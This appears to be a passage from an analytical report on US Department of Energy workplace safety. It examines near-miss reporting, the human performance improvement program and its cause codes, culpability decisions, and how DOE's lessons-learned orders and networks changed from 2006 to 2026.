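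National statistics also give some reason to doubt that nonfatal injuries and deaths have the same causes. *Preventing death on the job*, an article in the safety trade magazine ISHN, reports that US rates of nonfatal work injuries fell from 2003 to 2006, while the number of deaths rose and the death rate did not change. But three years is a short period, and employers can leave out minor injuries more easily than deaths.

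The premise is more plausible when the near miss and the accident involve the same hazard. A month after the column fell at Los Alamos, rigging failed at a non-DOE building site in Evanston, Illinois. The falling steel beams killed one worker and severely injured another. DOE called the two incidents similar, and both involved falling loads. But the Los Alamos rope had hidden damage in its core, and DOE did not show that the Evanston rigging failed for the same reason.

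DOE's near misses should be better warnings than minor injuries in general, because they are defined by what nearly happened. Even a hundred cut fingers, for example, reveal little about the risk of a crane accident. However, the injury avoided in a near miss could range from a broken wrist to a death, and after 2017 the report level no longer distinguished between them.

#### Are near misses more frequent?

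Stuart King of the Energy Institute, a professional body, argues in New Energy World that companies with good safety records have too few incidents each year to show a trend, and that near misses give them more data.

From 2022 to 2025, DOE received 288 reports of near misses through ORPS and 579 of injuries and harmful exposures, or about one near miss for every two injuries or exposures. Heinrich's ratio of ten incidents without injury for every injury would imply almost 5,800 near misses.

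The Office of Science reported 38 near misses in eight years, fewer than five a year for all its laboratories together, so ORPS did not gain the large sample that is supposed to make near misses useful. The low count does not show that near misses were rare at the laboratories, because DOE's definition excluded events that a barrier had stopped, program offices could keep the reports out of ORPS, and workers may not have mentioned many of them. Heinrich's ratio is not a reliable standard either. Rebbitt, another critic, points out that Heinrich's original data no longer exist for others to check, and Taxis and colleagues found no fixed ratio in health care.

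#### Does fixing the causes prevent accidents?

The most relevant large studies are of US mines, which must report certain dangerous events, such as roof falls, fires and hoist failures, even if nobody is hurt. Yorio and Moore studied more than 25,000 mines from 2000 to 2012 and found that mines with more of the less severe incidents in one year were more likely to have a death in the next. The effects formed a triangle, with more severe incidents predicting deaths more strongly, under some definitions of severity but not others.

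*Lagging or leading?* (Yorio, Haas and colleagues, 2020) followed 24,910 mines from 2006 to 2017, adjusting for hours worked. Each additional near miss was associated with 3 percent higher odds of a fatal event the following year. If the increases compound, as they do in the study's model, ten additional near misses correspond to odds about a third higher. More serious events were not consistently associated with larger increases. The increase was 4 percent for each injury that needed medical treatment but no time off or restricted work, and 2 percent for each that led to lost or restricted days. Permanently disabling injuries had no significant association with fatal events.

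This is good evidence that near misses can identify a dangerous mine, but it is not evidence that correcting their causes saves lives. Yorio and colleagues themselves distinguish prediction from causation. A mine with unstable rock will probably have more roof falls and more deaths whether or not its managers learn from the roof falls. Testing the third premise would require comparing sites that fixed the causes of their near misses with similar sites that did not. In a later article, Moore recommends the triangle for the more modest purpose of deciding which of a company's operations need resources most.

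DOE wrote that many catastrophes had followed near misses that people ignored. But looking only at catastrophes leaves out the ignored near misses that weren't followed by one, so it cannot show how much a typical near miss raises the risk of catastrophe.

Some DOE sites did fix the problems they found. After the rope failure, the organization involved at Los Alamos decided to replace its synthetic hoist ropes every year, whatever they looked like. In another case there, a specialist entered a room while its low-oxygen alarm was sounding. The sign forbidding entry was 11 feet above the floor. The laboratory moved the sign to eye level and installed an emergency nitrogen shutoff switch outside the door.

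A report can help prevent accidents only if somebody acts on it. According to Berkeley Lab's *Operating Experience Level 3* (2016), a DOE safety notice on the laboratory's website, sites reported 36 hazardous electrical events to DOE's occurrence reporting system (ORPS) in the first five months of 2016, and indicated in 32 of the reports that they had assigned no corrective actions. They may have assigned some later or made simple repairs on the spot.

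### What a steady count can mean

DOE's near-miss count hardly changed in eight years, possibly because the laboratories were about as safe at the end as at the beginning. The count also depends on whether workers notice and mention a near miss, and whether managers then categorize it as one and send it to ORPS.

Suppose 700 near misses happen in a year and workers report one in ten to ORPS, giving 70 reports. If near misses then fall to 350 and workers report one in five, the count is still 70, even though the laboratories have become twice as safe. The count could also stay the same while safety declines, if workers became less willing to report. The count follows safety if workers' willingness to report is steady, but nobody can tell from the count alone whether it is.

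Managers' habits could also keep the number of reported near misses steady. A site used to filing three or four a year might report the most striking ones and handle the rest locally, however many there are. Differences between DOE's offices suggest that habit or local policy matters. Near misses made up 4 percent of the Office of Science's reports from 2018 to 2025 but 18 percent of those from the Office of Energy Efficiency and Renewable Energy. The offices' different work may explain part of this gap, and so may their freedom to keep such reports local.

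A change in the count would also be hard to interpret. A rise could reflect greater danger, greater openness or both. The Department of Energy regards consistent near-miss reporting as a mark of a strong safety culture and warns that an absence of reports can indicate a weak one, so by that standard an increase is a good sign. In the mining data, however, more near misses meant a higher risk of death.

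Yorio and colleagues found that in the year after a fatal event, a mine's near-miss reports were 67 percent higher than would otherwise be expected, while its injury counts did not change significantly. It seems likely that a death made people report events they would not have reported before. If the mines had simply become more dangerous, injuries should probably have risen too.

To tell these explanations apart at its own sites, DOE would need to estimate how many near misses never reached ORPS, using a second source such as clinic records or confidential interviews with workers.

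## Human error, causes and the human performance improvement program

In the 2000s DOE adopted a method from the nuclear power industry, under the name human performance improvement (HPI), to find out why workers made errors such as opening the wrong valve or cutting into a live cable. Investigators start from the error and look for what made it likely and why nothing stopped it from doing harm, which counts of occurrences don't show.

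The Department of Energy's *Human Performance Improvement Handbook, Volume 1* (2009) explains the concepts, and a second volume describes tools for workers and managers. Both are guidance and add no requirements. In April 2026 the department still listed them as current and last updated in June 2009, although a revision had been under way since at least 2024.

### Where the ideas came from

DOE modeled its human performance courses on one from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which US utilities founded after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. DOE also drew heavily on INPO manuals from 2002 and 2006. In 2010 Sandia, a nuclear weapons laboratory, was giving its managers a day-long course on how the organization, its leaders and individual fallibility affect performance (Sandia, 2010).

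Much of the theory came from the British psychologist James Reason, who wrote *Human Error* (1990). He argued that operators who make the last mistake before an accident have usually inherited problems from designers, planners and managers. In his best-known model, called the Swiss cheese model, each defense against a hazard is a slice with holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up. The Department of Energy's *Causal Analysis* (2024), a technical standard for investigators, adds that the holes grow, shrink and move, and that one defense can wear away another.

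DOE condensed the theory into five principles:

1. Even the best people make mistakes.
2. Situations that make errors likely are predictable, manageable and preventable.
3. An organization's processes and values influence how individuals behave.
4. People perform well because leaders, peers and subordinates encourage and reinforce it.
5. People can avoid events by understanding why mistakes occur and applying the lessons of past ones.

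The first principle has the largest practical consequence. If no amount of training or motivation can make people infallible, a site also needs defenses that work after somebody makes a mistake. DOE points out that reducing errors makes events less frequent but no less severe, so only these defenses can limit the damage.

### The anatomy of an event

In DOE's "anatomy of an event", weaknesses in the organization create poor conditions at the job site and flaws in the defenses. Someone then takes an action that sets off the event. Breaking any link in this chain may prevent the event.

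An example in the 2024 standard shows how the terms differ. At an unnamed site, an acting pipefitter was excavating indoors with a jackhammer, at the spot planners had chosen for a sump (a pit for collecting liquid), when the jackhammer hit a 13,200-volt cable.

| Term | Meaning | In the cable accident |
|---|---|---|
| Initiating action | The act that sets off the event, whether correct, mistaken or against the rules | Jackhammering into the cable |
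| Active error | An unintended departure from expected behavior, with immediate bad results | Arguably none, since the pipefitter was digging in the planned place |
| Violation | A deliberate departure from a known rule | None evident, since the pipefitter did not know that the job needed a permit |
| Error precursor | A condition at the job site that makes an error more likely | Lack of knowledge about indoor excavation |
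| Defense, also called a control or barrier | Anything that prevents the harm or limits it | Drawings, the excavation permit, protective equipment |
| Latent organizational weakness | A hidden flaw in procedures, design, training or management that makes errors more likely or more harmful | No way for field staff to pass on wiring changes to the people who updated the drawings |

A latent error is one whose effects stay hidden for a time, such as the miscalculation before the P-reactor start-up in 1988. Front-line workers can make latent errors too, for instance by fitting the wrong gasket.

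A precursor, such as time pressure, is present while somebody is doing the job, whereas the organizational weakness behind it may be a scheduling system that leaves too little time for every job of that type. DOE sorts precursors into four groups, shown here with the first precursor listed in each: the demands of the task (time pressure), the work environment (distractions), the individual's capabilities (unfamiliarity with the task) and human nature (stress). Some organizations give workers a laminated card of precursors to review before a job.

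The Department of Energy (DOE) attributes about 80 percent of events to human error and 20 percent to equipment failure. It attributes about 70 percent of the human error to organizational weaknesses and 30 percent to individual mistakes, so mistakes by individual workers account for only about 24 percent of all events. However, DOE took these figures from general books on accidents, not from its own occurrence reports. The 80 percent also includes errors by designers and managers. Since people design, build and maintain all the equipment, an investigator who looks back far enough can find human error behind almost any event.

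A study for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which regulates US power reactors, gives firmer support for looking beyond the last person involved. Investigators found 270 errors in 35 events at nuclear power plants over six years, or nearly eight per event, and classed 81 percent of them as latent. An investigation that stopped at one worker's mistake would have missed most of the errors.

### Skill, rules and knowledge

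The handbook also uses a scheme from the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen that sorts errors by how much conscious thought the person was giving to the task. For example, an experienced driver controls the car by skill, follows the speed limit by rule and uses knowledge of the local roads to get around a traffic jam.

| Mode | Typical way of going wrong | Chance of error | Share of errors in nuclear power |
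|---|---|---|---|
| Skill-based: practiced actions with little conscious thought | Inattention | Less than 1 in 10,000 in ideal conditions | 25% |
| Rule-based: matching the situation to a learned or written rule | Misreading the situation | About 1 in 1,000 | 60% |
| Knowledge-based: working out an unfamiliar problem | A wrong mental picture of the system | 1 in 10 to 1 in 2 | 15% |

People move between these modes within a single job. DOE describes a worker opening valves at a chemical plant, mostly by habit. When an alarm sounds, the worker switches to rules that link symptoms to a cause and the cause to a response. If no rule fits, the worker has to reason from chemistry or engineering, which is slow and stressful.

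The error rates imply that ten knowledge-based decisions will produce one to five errors. Producing as many errors would take at least 10,000 to 50,000 routine actions. The rates are rough because they depend on what counts as a single action, and because nuclear operators probably follow written procedures more often than laboratory researchers do.

DOE warns that research is not knowledge-based work just because the people doing it know a lot, and suggests that "lack of knowledge" would be a better name for the mode. It argues that a well-controlled experiment depends mostly on skills and rules. But the next page of the handbook lists "conducting scientific experiments" as a knowledge-based activity, so it is inconsistent about how to classify a laboratory's main work.

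The modes are more useful for choosing a remedy. In DOE's example, an electrician replaced an indicator bulb on a hydraulic system while others were working on the system. The electrician knew it was unsafe to turn the system on, but pressed the switch out of habit to test the new bulb. Retraining would not have helped, because the electrician already knew the danger. DOE calls retraining after such slips a waste of time and "an insult to the worker", and suggests looking at distractions, fatigue and working conditions.

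Retraining makes more sense after a rule-based error, when somebody has learned a bad rule or misunderstood a good one. A London rail crash killed 35 people in 1988 after an electrician bent old signal wires out of the way instead of cutting them off or insulating them. The wires touched the new equipment and produced a false green signal. Nobody had trained the electrician properly or corrected the habit.

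### The tools and their limits

The best-known HPI tools are short routines before, during and after a job:

- In a **pre-job briefing**, the crew discusses the critical steps, the likely errors, the worst that could happen and the defenses against it.
- For **self-checking**, a worker pauses before an action, thinks about it, acts and then reviews the result.
- In **three-way communication**, one person gives an instruction, the other repeats it back and the first confirms that the repetition is right.
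- Workers with a **questioning attitude** look for unexpected conditions and test assumptions. DOE treats phrases such as "I think" and "we've always" as warnings that somebody is assuming something.
- In a **post-job review**, the crew records surprises, minor errors, poor instructions and missing tools, so that planners can improve the next job.

A questioning attitude helps only if managers respond to the questions people raise. At the P-reactor, the start-up went ahead even though the operators had spoken up.

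In 2009 DOE made self-checking the main tool for skill-based work, but in 2024 it wrote that people have difficulty recognizing their own errors, so a self-check is itself "inherently prone to be erroneous".

Having a second person check the work should make it more reliable. In DOE's example, a technician makes an error once in 1,000 tasks and a supervisor misses an error once in 1,000 checks. If their errors are independent, an error gets past both only once in a million tasks. If the supervisor trusts the technician and does not look closely, the rate goes back to one in 1,000.

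Intermediate cases are much closer to the second figure. If the supervisor properly checks a random half of the tasks, an error gets through about once in 2,000 tasks. Checking only half the tasks therefore gives almost none of the calculated benefit, and the signature on the form looks the same whether or not the supervisor checked properly.

### How analysts coded causes

DOE wanted occurrence reports to include causes as well as descriptions from the start. DOE's *Root Cause Analysis Guidance Document* (1992) called root cause analysis "central" to the 1990 reporting order, two years after the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board had complained that sites' analyses were too shallow. DOE issued another guide in 2003, replaced it with *Occurrence Reporting Causal Analysis* (DOE-STD-1197-2011) in 2011, and has since replaced that with the 2024 standard.

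An analyst first works out what happened, often by drawing a timeline. They may then list the defenses and ask why each failed, or compare the job with a similar one that went well. The analyst assigns a code to each cause only after these steps. The codes let DOE look for patterns across sites.

The codes came from the Department of Energy's *Causal Analysis Tree* (2011), a chart attached to the 2011 standard. Its seven main branches cover design, equipment, human performance, management, communication, training, and other problems such as the weather. Each branch divides twice. In the code A4B3C08, for example, A4 means a management problem, B3 narrows it to how work was organized and planned, and C08 means that planners did not identify special circumstances when they defined the job.

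In the 2024 version, analysts can choose from 56 codes for management problems and 26 for human performance. DOE intends analysts to pair every human performance code with one from another branch. An analyst who chooses "inattention", for example, should also find what contributed to it, such as a confusing label or a rushed schedule.

DOE also retired 12 of the older human performance codes and added 18. One retired code was for workers who had not adequately checked their own work. DOE explained that only "hindsight bias" allows someone to say that a check would have caught the error and prevented the incident. Another retired code, for a "mental lapse", was too general to explain how the error had occurred.

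None of the retired codes has a single replacement, so anyone studying trends across the change has to reread the old reports. The coded sample is also small. As Berkeley Lab explained to its staff, DOE O 232.2A required cause codes in final reports for High-level occurrences, which made up only about one report in ten.

### One accident, two explanations

The cable accident shows how an analyst's conclusion, and the corrective actions that follow, depend on where the analyst stops looking for causes. In its table of failed defenses, DOE wrote that the worker "did not elect to wear appropriate PPE" (personal protective equipment). No one had obtained an indoor excavation permit either. An analyst could stop at these two facts and conclude that worker error caused the accident. The site would then probably retrain the pipefitters, remind them to wear protective equipment and perhaps discipline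 the one involved.

In the next column of the same table, however, DOE notes that the site required no hazard controls for jackhammering, so the pipefitter had not broken any rule about protective equipment. The planner did not know about the excavation permit either.

DOE also identified earlier problems by comparing the job with a normal project. An environmental group, whose proper role was to support and oversee such projects, had taken over the design and removed the safety review. It approved the work packages itself, and nobody did a preliminary hazard analysis. The drawings were preliminary and did not show the cable. Electricians or others had changed the wiring over time but had no way to tell the people who maintained the drawings.

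| Question | Explanation that stops at the worker | Explanation that reaches the organization |
|---|---|---|
| Why was there no permit? | The pipefitter failed to get one | Neither the planner nor the pipefitters knew about the requirement |
| Why was there no protective equipment? | The pipefitter chose not to wear it | The site required no hazard controls for the task |
| Why was the sump above a cable? | The question does not come up | A support group had taken over the design, without a safety review or accurate drawings |
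| What should change? | Retrain and remind the pipefitters | Restore the reviews, correct the drawings, build the permit into planning and check the group's other projects |

The first set of corrective actions has some value. A pipefitter who knew about the permit might have asked for one, and somebody might then have searched for cables. But a search that relied on the same outdated drawings could have missed this cable. Retraining the pipefitters would also not help an electrician or plumber working on another of the group's projects.

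The second set costs more, takes longer and requires managers to find fault with their own decisions, so managers have a reason to prefer the first.

### Deciding whether a person is to blame

Individuals can still be held responsible when a site looks for organizational causes. The Department of Energy wants sites to have a "just culture", in which managers do not blame people for honest mistakes but do censure those who willfully break rules. Occurrence reporting depends on this, because workers who expect punishment for an honest mistake have good reason not to report it.

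The handbook includes a culpability decision tree and two tests based on Reason's work. In Reason's version, a manager first asks whether the person intended both the act and the harm, which would make the act sabotage. The manager then asks whether the person was under the influence of alcohol or drugs, and whether the person knowingly broke a procedure. If so, the manager checks whether the procedure was available, workable, understandable and correct. Finally, the manager asks whether the person has a history of unsafe acts.

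The substitution test is whether someone else with the same training and experience would have done the same thing in those circumstances. If so, blaming the individual is pointless. The foresight test is whether the person knowingly did something that an average worker would have recognized as likely to lead to a dangerous error.

The pipefitter in the cable accident would very probably pass the substitution test. Neither the planner nor the other pipefitters knew about the permit requirement, so a different pipefitter would have started digging too.

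In a harder case, from a DOE production plant in the late 1980s, a faulty pump was holding up the restart of a system. Supervisors had failed to get it replaced through the official work control system, so a shift manager and a few shift supervisors replaced it themselves over a weekend. They broke rules on work control, quality inspection, worker certification and union jobs. The contractor suspended them without pay and demoted the shift manager.

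The group broke the rules knowingly, which made this a violation rather than an error. But the official procedure had not produced a working pump, and DOE concedes that doing the job as a group, given the urgency, had "seemed to make good sense". A manager applying Reason's questions could justify some discipline, but would also have to ask why the work control system could not get a pump replaced. DOE mentions the penalties but does not mention fixing that system.

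According to DOE, most violations are well intentioned, and people commit them to get the job done the way they think managers want. DOE ranks a low chance of detection first among the circumstances that encourage violations, and the absence of anyone in authority second. This ranking supports closer supervision, but the pump case suggests fixing rules that prevent people from doing their work.

The tree also leaves the judgment to managers, whose own decisions may have contributed to the event. In 2024 DOE described the purpose of the evaluation as dividing culpability between the individual or team and the organization's management systems, so a manager can have a stake in the result. In the handbook's reading guide, DOE recommends the chapter containing the tree to managers and trainers, but not to the individual workers they would use it to judge.

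### Whether the program reduced events

EPRI, the research institute of the US electric power industry, wrote that human performance programs had been "proven to reduce errors" and gave two before-and-after comparisons. From 1985 to 1999, significant events at US nuclear power units fell from 2.38 per unit per year to 0.03. From 1995 to 2000, according to the National Safety Council, DOE occurrences caused by human error fell by half.

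The DOE figure comes from too early a period to be good evidence for the handbook's program. DOE based its courses on INPO material from 2002 and 2006. Some sites may have used similar methods before then, but DOE also rewrote its reporting order in 1995 and 1997, and analysts may have changed how they decided what counted as human error.

The fall at nuclear power plants is too large to dismiss as a change in labeling. But there was no control group, and the utilities were changing much else in those 15 years. INPO attributed three of every four significant events from 1995 to 1999 to human error. If that share held in 1999, events with other causes had fallen to about 0.0075 per unit per year. Even if other causes had produced only a tenth of the events in 1985, their rate would have fallen 97 percent, from about 0.24.

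Events not attributed to human error therefore seem to have become much rarer too. Fewer maintenance mistakes could explain part of this decline, since they would also make equipment more reliable. But better equipment and stricter regulation could have reduced both kinds of event without any course on human error.

The handbook adds little evidence. DOE supports its claim that HPI also improves quality and efficiency by citing a book on reliable organizations, a magazine article about veterans' hospitals, a government press release and the website of a nuclear industry group.

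A better test would compare DOE sites that adopted the tools early with those that adopted them later, adjusting for hours worked. The result would still be hard to interpret from ORPS data. DOE describes HPI as a way of thinking rather than a program, and EPRI advised facilities that they could introduce the tools a few at a time over several years, so many sites would have no clear starting date. The method also encourages people to report their mistakes, so injury records would be a more reliable measure than the number of reports.

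### The objection to counting errors

The safety researchers Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel object to treating errors as things to count and eliminate. Dekker argues that "error" is a judgment people make after they know the outcome, and that the same action would have passed as normal work if nothing had gone wrong. Hollnagel stresses that instructions never fully fit the real situation, so workers always adjust what they do. These adjustments usually make the work succeed but occasionally make it fail, so an organization that studies only the failures will misunderstand them.

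Parts of the 2009 handbook support the charge that HPI still puts the fault in the worker. DOE states that error is a "symptom of deeper trouble in the system", but spends pages on unsafe attitudes such as pride, heroism and fatalism. It attributes engineers' undetected errors partly to personality, saying that engineers as a group tend to be introverted and more critical of others than of themselves. The evidence for this included personality profiles of more than 300 newly hired engineers and their mentors at Savannah River, but such profiles cannot show why a review process failed to catch a wrong calculation.

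EFCOG, the association of DOE contractors that helped interpret the reporting criteria, used similar language in its HPI guidance, which says that people trained on a hazard are "far less likely to make errors" in that area. The pipefitters' ignorance of the permit fits this advice, but the missing safety review and the outdated drawings do not.

Practitioners at DOE sites and elsewhere have responded by shifting the emphasis, and often the name, to "human and organizational performance". Todd Conklin, formerly of Los Alamos, helped popularize this version, which is based on the ideas that error is normal, blame fixes nothing and context drives behavior. The Department of Energy (2012) moved in the same direction with an accident analysis handbook that has investigators compare how people did the work with how others had planned it, which is close to Hollnagel's concern.

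The 2024 standard addresses some of Dekker's points. The Department of Energy (DOE) tells analysts to establish what each person was trying to achieve, was paying attention to and knew at each critical moment. Besides the pairing of codes, DOE added a code for people who depart from a requirement because they believe it is the best feasible option. It grouped this code with errors of knowledge and kept a separate one for intentional violations. Under the new code, analysts might see the supervisors who replaced the pump as people choosing among bad options rather than as rule breakers.

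This is a strong reply to the criticism about blaming workers, but a weaker one to the criticism about hindsight, because an analyst can also misjudge managers in hindsight. Managers may have approved many jobs on preliminary drawings before the cable accident without anybody hitting a cable. Using such drawings may have seemed a sensible way to save weeks, even though it looks like an obvious organizational weakness after the accident.

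DOE still has reason to count causes, because without common codes nobody could search thousands of reports for a problem that several sites share. But to find out whether a supposed cause is more common before accidents, DOE would also need to know how often it is present when work goes well, and successful jobs do not produce occurrence reports.

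## Lessons learned and the networks that share them

After the cable accident, the site where it happened could correct its drawings and restore its safety reviews. Another laboratory with equally outdated drawings would benefit only if someone there heard about the accident and acted on it. DOE shares such lessons through a separate program, which has had its own order since 2006 and relied on looser networks before that.

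### Four things called a lesson learned

DOE O 210.2B, the current order on operating experience, defines a lesson learned as a good work practice or innovative approach captured and shared so that others repeat it, or a bad practice or experience captured and shared to prevent a recurrence (DOE, 2026). By this definition, a lesson counts as learned once somebody has written it down and circulated it, even if nobody else reads it.

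In 2000, the Society for Effective Lessons Learned Sharing (SELLS), a network of DOE and contractor staff, defined a lesson learned more strictly, as knowledge that "causes a worker or an organization to improve a process or activity". Fosshage, an engineer at Sandia, reports this definition in *Considerations for Implementing an Organizational Lessons Learned Process* (2013) and adds that many organizations came to see a lesson as merely "identified" until others had shared and applied it.

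The phrase therefore covers four different things:

| What has happened | Example | Evidence it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| An event recorded | A site reports that a worker hit a buried cable | An occurrence report |
| A lesson written | The site explains what others should check before digging indoors | A database entry |
| A lesson read | A planner at another laboratory finds the entry before a similar job | A reading record, at best |
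| A practice changed | That laboratory starts searching for cables before indoor digging | A new procedure that people follow |

Each can happen without the next. A site can also change its own practice without writing anything for others.

The lessons charted in Blowitski's 2006 presentation to DOE staff, *DOE Corporate Operating Experience Program*, total 2,385 since 1994, or fewer than 200 a year. Sites filed on average more than ten times as many occurrence reports, so most occurrences probably produced no lesson of their own. There may have been nothing new to learn from many of them. Ruocco (2018), in *DOE's Corporate Operating Experience Program*, says that many lessons come from occurrence reports and that lessons cite the report on the same event. A reader can therefore trace a lesson to its origin, but not to the people who used it.

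### From SELLS to OPEXShare

The Society for Effective Lessons Learned Sharing was a volunteer organization with members from DOE's programs, field offices, sites and contractors. In *Lead Office Role and Functions*, Blowitski recommended the society's monthly conference calls and twice-yearly workshops to contractors. Members could also subscribe to a "push" e-mail system, choosing which types of lesson to receive and whether to get them daily, weekly or monthly.

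The e-mails drew on the DOE Corporate Lessons Learned Database, which had 2,752 registered users in October 2006. DOE later merged the nuclear weapons agency's separate lessons page into the database. DOE also ended anonymous access, according to its *Lessons Learned Database Login* page.

DOE then replaced the volunteers with appointed members. Under its *Charter for the Operating Experience Committee* (2014), a published copy of an older document, DOE dissolved SELLS and set up the committee in its place. This happened between October 2006, when Blowitski was still recommending SELLS, and February 2011, when a DOE review described the committee as already at work. The committee's core members are the operating experience coordinators that DOE offices and contractors must designate. Other DOE and contractor employees and interested outsiders can join as associates.

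By 2018 the committee was holding a workshop every year and a webinar every two months where members discussed occurrence reports. With appointed coordinators, each site had someone whose job included reading other sites' lessons, which a society of volunteers could not guarantee. But the committee exists to support managers, and DOE gave it no power to make a site act on anything it discussed.

OPEXShare, the newest network, began as a local system. In 2018 DOE's Richland office, which oversees work at Hanford, was running OPEXShare and reposting lessons to it from the corporate database. According to DOE's *Lessons Learned Database*, OPEXShare has since replaced that database and is open to private as well as government users. DOE approves each user and bars classified data.

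The changeover has been untidy. DOE still says on its program page that project management lessons go into the old database. But Berkeley Lab's *Project Management Lessons Learned Are Now Easier to Find* (2025) told staff that OPEXShare had recently expanded its collection of them. Berkeley Lab also keeps its own lessons database. In the August 2026 order, DOE still tells contractors to submit lessons to the Corporate Lessons Learned Database and does not mention OPEXShare.

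DOE does not seem to have published usage figures for OPEXShare or a survey of its users. The 2006 figure for the old database is only half the estimated 5,500 contractor workers at Hanford alone in 2016. It is hard to interpret, because a registered coordinator might have passed each lesson to hundreds of colleagues, and other users might not have read the e-mails at all.

Some lessons are likely to go unread. Fosshage lists several reasons from earlier research: there is too much material to search, people don't know what to search for, and their work leaves them no time to try. In national security work, security rules may also forbid including the details that would show a reader why a lesson applies.

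DOE's 2006 standard form for lessons addressed the difficulty of searching for them. Writers labeled each lesson by type of work and by hazard, such as lasers or confined spaces. They also gave it a color, from red for an event with a serious outcome to green for a good practice. DOE told them to recommend specific actions "rather than reminders".

### The Safety Board and the three orders

DOE made the program binding after two failures outside the department. The space shuttle Columbia broke up in February 2003, and a year earlier severe corrosion was found in the reactor vessel lid at the Davis-Besse nuclear power plant in Ohio. On 21 May 2004 the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) issued a recommendation on DOE's oversight of dangerous nuclear work. Among other things, the board wanted corrective action plans based on DOE's own reviews of the two events.

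DOE answered in December with a plan that included a better operating experience program, modeled on the one run by INPO, the nuclear power industry's institute. DNFSB (2005) rejected the plan on 14 February because it lacked detail. The Board had complained in 1990 that nobody was compiling occurrence reports into lessons. It now wanted DOE to explain more clearly how the operating experience program would get people to act on the lessons, or in its words, the "mechanisms to be used to drive corrective actions".

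DOE's July 2005 *Columbia / Davis-Besse Action Plan* put operating experience first among five lessons from the two events. DOE approved the first order, DOE O 210.2, on 12 June 2006. A month later Shearer (2006), the acting assistant secretary for safety, sent it to the Board to fulfill a commitment in DOE's revised plan.

Besides the Board's influence, Blowitski mentions criticism from executives, who thought that managers gave the existing efforts too little support and that analysts focused on single events instead of trends.

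DOE replaced the order with DOE O 210.2A on 8 April 2011, then replaced that with DOE O 210.2B on 5 August 2026, during a wider revision of its directives. The clauses on purpose, cancellation and applicability hardly changed in 2026. The new order drops "complex-wide" from the description of a "DOE wide" program to manage operating experience (DOE, 2011), and changes "will be construed" to "shall be construed" in the clause that protects the weapons agency's authority to set its own policies.

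DOE also kept the program's link to occurrence reporting. Under the 2026 order, headquarters must summarize occurrence reports daily and look for trends in them. However, Fermilab's contract no longer includes the order under which its operator filed such reports.

### Which documents need an answer

Headquarters collects lessons from sites and also publishes its own documents. Since 2011 it has graded the most important ones from Level 1 to Level 3. The 2026 order sets out who issues each kind and what the recipients must do.

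| Document | Issued by | Action | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1: the most significant events or trends | Deputy Secretary | Assess whether it applies, take or plan actions with dates, and verify that they are complete | Formal response through the under secretaries, affirming that the site has met expectations or will do so by the deadline |
| Level 2: potentially significant safety issues | Chief of the safety office | Review the issue and take the stated actions, which are required, or recommended for the weapons agency | The document must include a formal method of feedback, but the order's entry for follow-up reports is blank |
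| Level 3: events or trends that deserve senior managers' attention | Safety office | As appropriate | None |
| Operating Experience Summary: articles on events at DOE and elsewhere | Safety office | As appropriate | None |
| Lessons learned report: written by any DOE organization | Safety office | As appropriate | None |

The Level 2 exception covers a large part of the department, since the National Nuclear Security Administration, the weapons agency, filed almost half of recent occurrence reports. The exception probably reflects the agency's legal right to set its own policies.

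Before 2011, DOE used four grades of operating experience documents. DOE's *Operating Experience Level 1, 2, and 3 Documents* explains that the new levels replaced Special Operations Reports, Safety Alerts, Safety Bulletins and Safety Advisories, and that DOE merged alerts and bulletins into Level 2. In 2005, by Blowitski's count, DOE issued one Special Operations Report, two alerts, 15 bulletins and three advisories. Sites had to respond in some way to 18 of these 21 documents, all except the advisories.

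By contrast, Ruocco's September 2018 slides list six Level 3 documents and three summaries for that year, none of which required a response. The slides include no new Level 1 or Level 2 documents, though some may have been issued.

The grade DOE gives a document can affect whether sites have to respond, as its handling of electrical safety shows. In August 2006 the Deputy Secretary issued a Special Operations Report on electrical safety, and sites had to act and report back. When headquarters again noticed frequent hazardous electrical events in 2016, it issued a Level 3 document, and sites did not have to respond. The later events may have been less serious, but most of the reports behind the 2016 document listed no corrective actions, so a required response might have been useful.

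### When a site must share a lesson

Under the 2026 order, a contractor must submit a lesson to the DOE database if it meets both parts of a test:

1. The experience is relevant to other DOE facilities, sites or programs.
2. The information could help to avoid adverse incidents, improve performance or save money.

The hoist rope failure at Los Alamos would easily pass the test, because other sites lift heavy loads and could inspect or replace their ropes. A wiring fault in a one-of-a-kind instrument might fail the first part, unless the mistake that caused it could happen elsewhere. The contractor makes this judgment itself and does not have to record it when it decides against sharing.

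In 2006 DOE gave contractors less choice about which lessons to share. The order that Shearer sent to the Board required contractors to enter lessons from the most serious accidents and occurrences, and from recurring ones, into the database, regardless of how valuable they thought the lessons were. Other lessons had to offer significant new information, be directly relevant elsewhere and have the potential for significant improvements or savings. Minor lessons can pass the 2026 test more easily because they need not be new, but no class of event now leads automatically to a shared lesson.

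DOE dropped other contractor duties in one or other of the two revisions:

| Contractor's duty | 2006 order | 2026 order |
|---|---|---|
| Screen DOE's documents | All corporate documents and all lessons in the database | Level 1, 2 and 3 documents |
| Screen experience from outside DOE | Whatever managers considered significant and relevant | Not listed |
| Act on what it learns | Build lessons into training, work planning, operations and design | Consider using the Level 1 to 3 documents, "as appropriate" |
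| Follow up | Track corrective actions and measure whether they worked | Not listed |
| Review its own program | Assess its effectiveness and report the results to DOE | Not listed |

Other rules, such as those on quality assurance, may still require a contractor to track its corrective actions, and DOE's field and program offices must still assess how well their operating experience programs work. However, the Board asked in 2005 for stronger means of getting sites to act, and the 2026 list omits the duties that came closest to providing them.

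The duties also weaken further down the chain of contracts, because a contractor must pass them on to subcontractors only as far as the risk requires. Blowitski considered it impractical to demand a lessons program from vendors and "Mom & Pop" operations, but reminded contractors that two people killed at DOE sites in 2004 were vendors. Subcontractors also appeared in many near-miss reports, so some of the people who most need the lessons may work for firms with no duty to read them.

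### The path of one lesson

The 2016 Level 3 document on hazardous electrical events can be traced from the original events to another laboratory. Headquarters identified the trend in sites' occurrence reports and published the document, and Berkeley Lab posted a copy on its website. The table compares each step with the checks that DOE's 2026 order requires, except for the first step, where the older reporting rules applied.

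| Step | Does anyone have to check it? |
|---|---|
| Sites report the events | In part. The Facility Representative heard about every reported event, but not necessarily about the others |
| Headquarters spots the trend and writes the document | Only the safety office itself, in a yearly review of the whole program |
| DOE posts the document and notifies registered users | **No.** Nobody has to find out who opens it |
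| The second laboratory screens it for relevance | **No.** The contractor must do the screening, but nobody has to review its answer |
| Planners and electricians read it | **No.** The contractor must distribute it, but need not confirm that the right people have read it |
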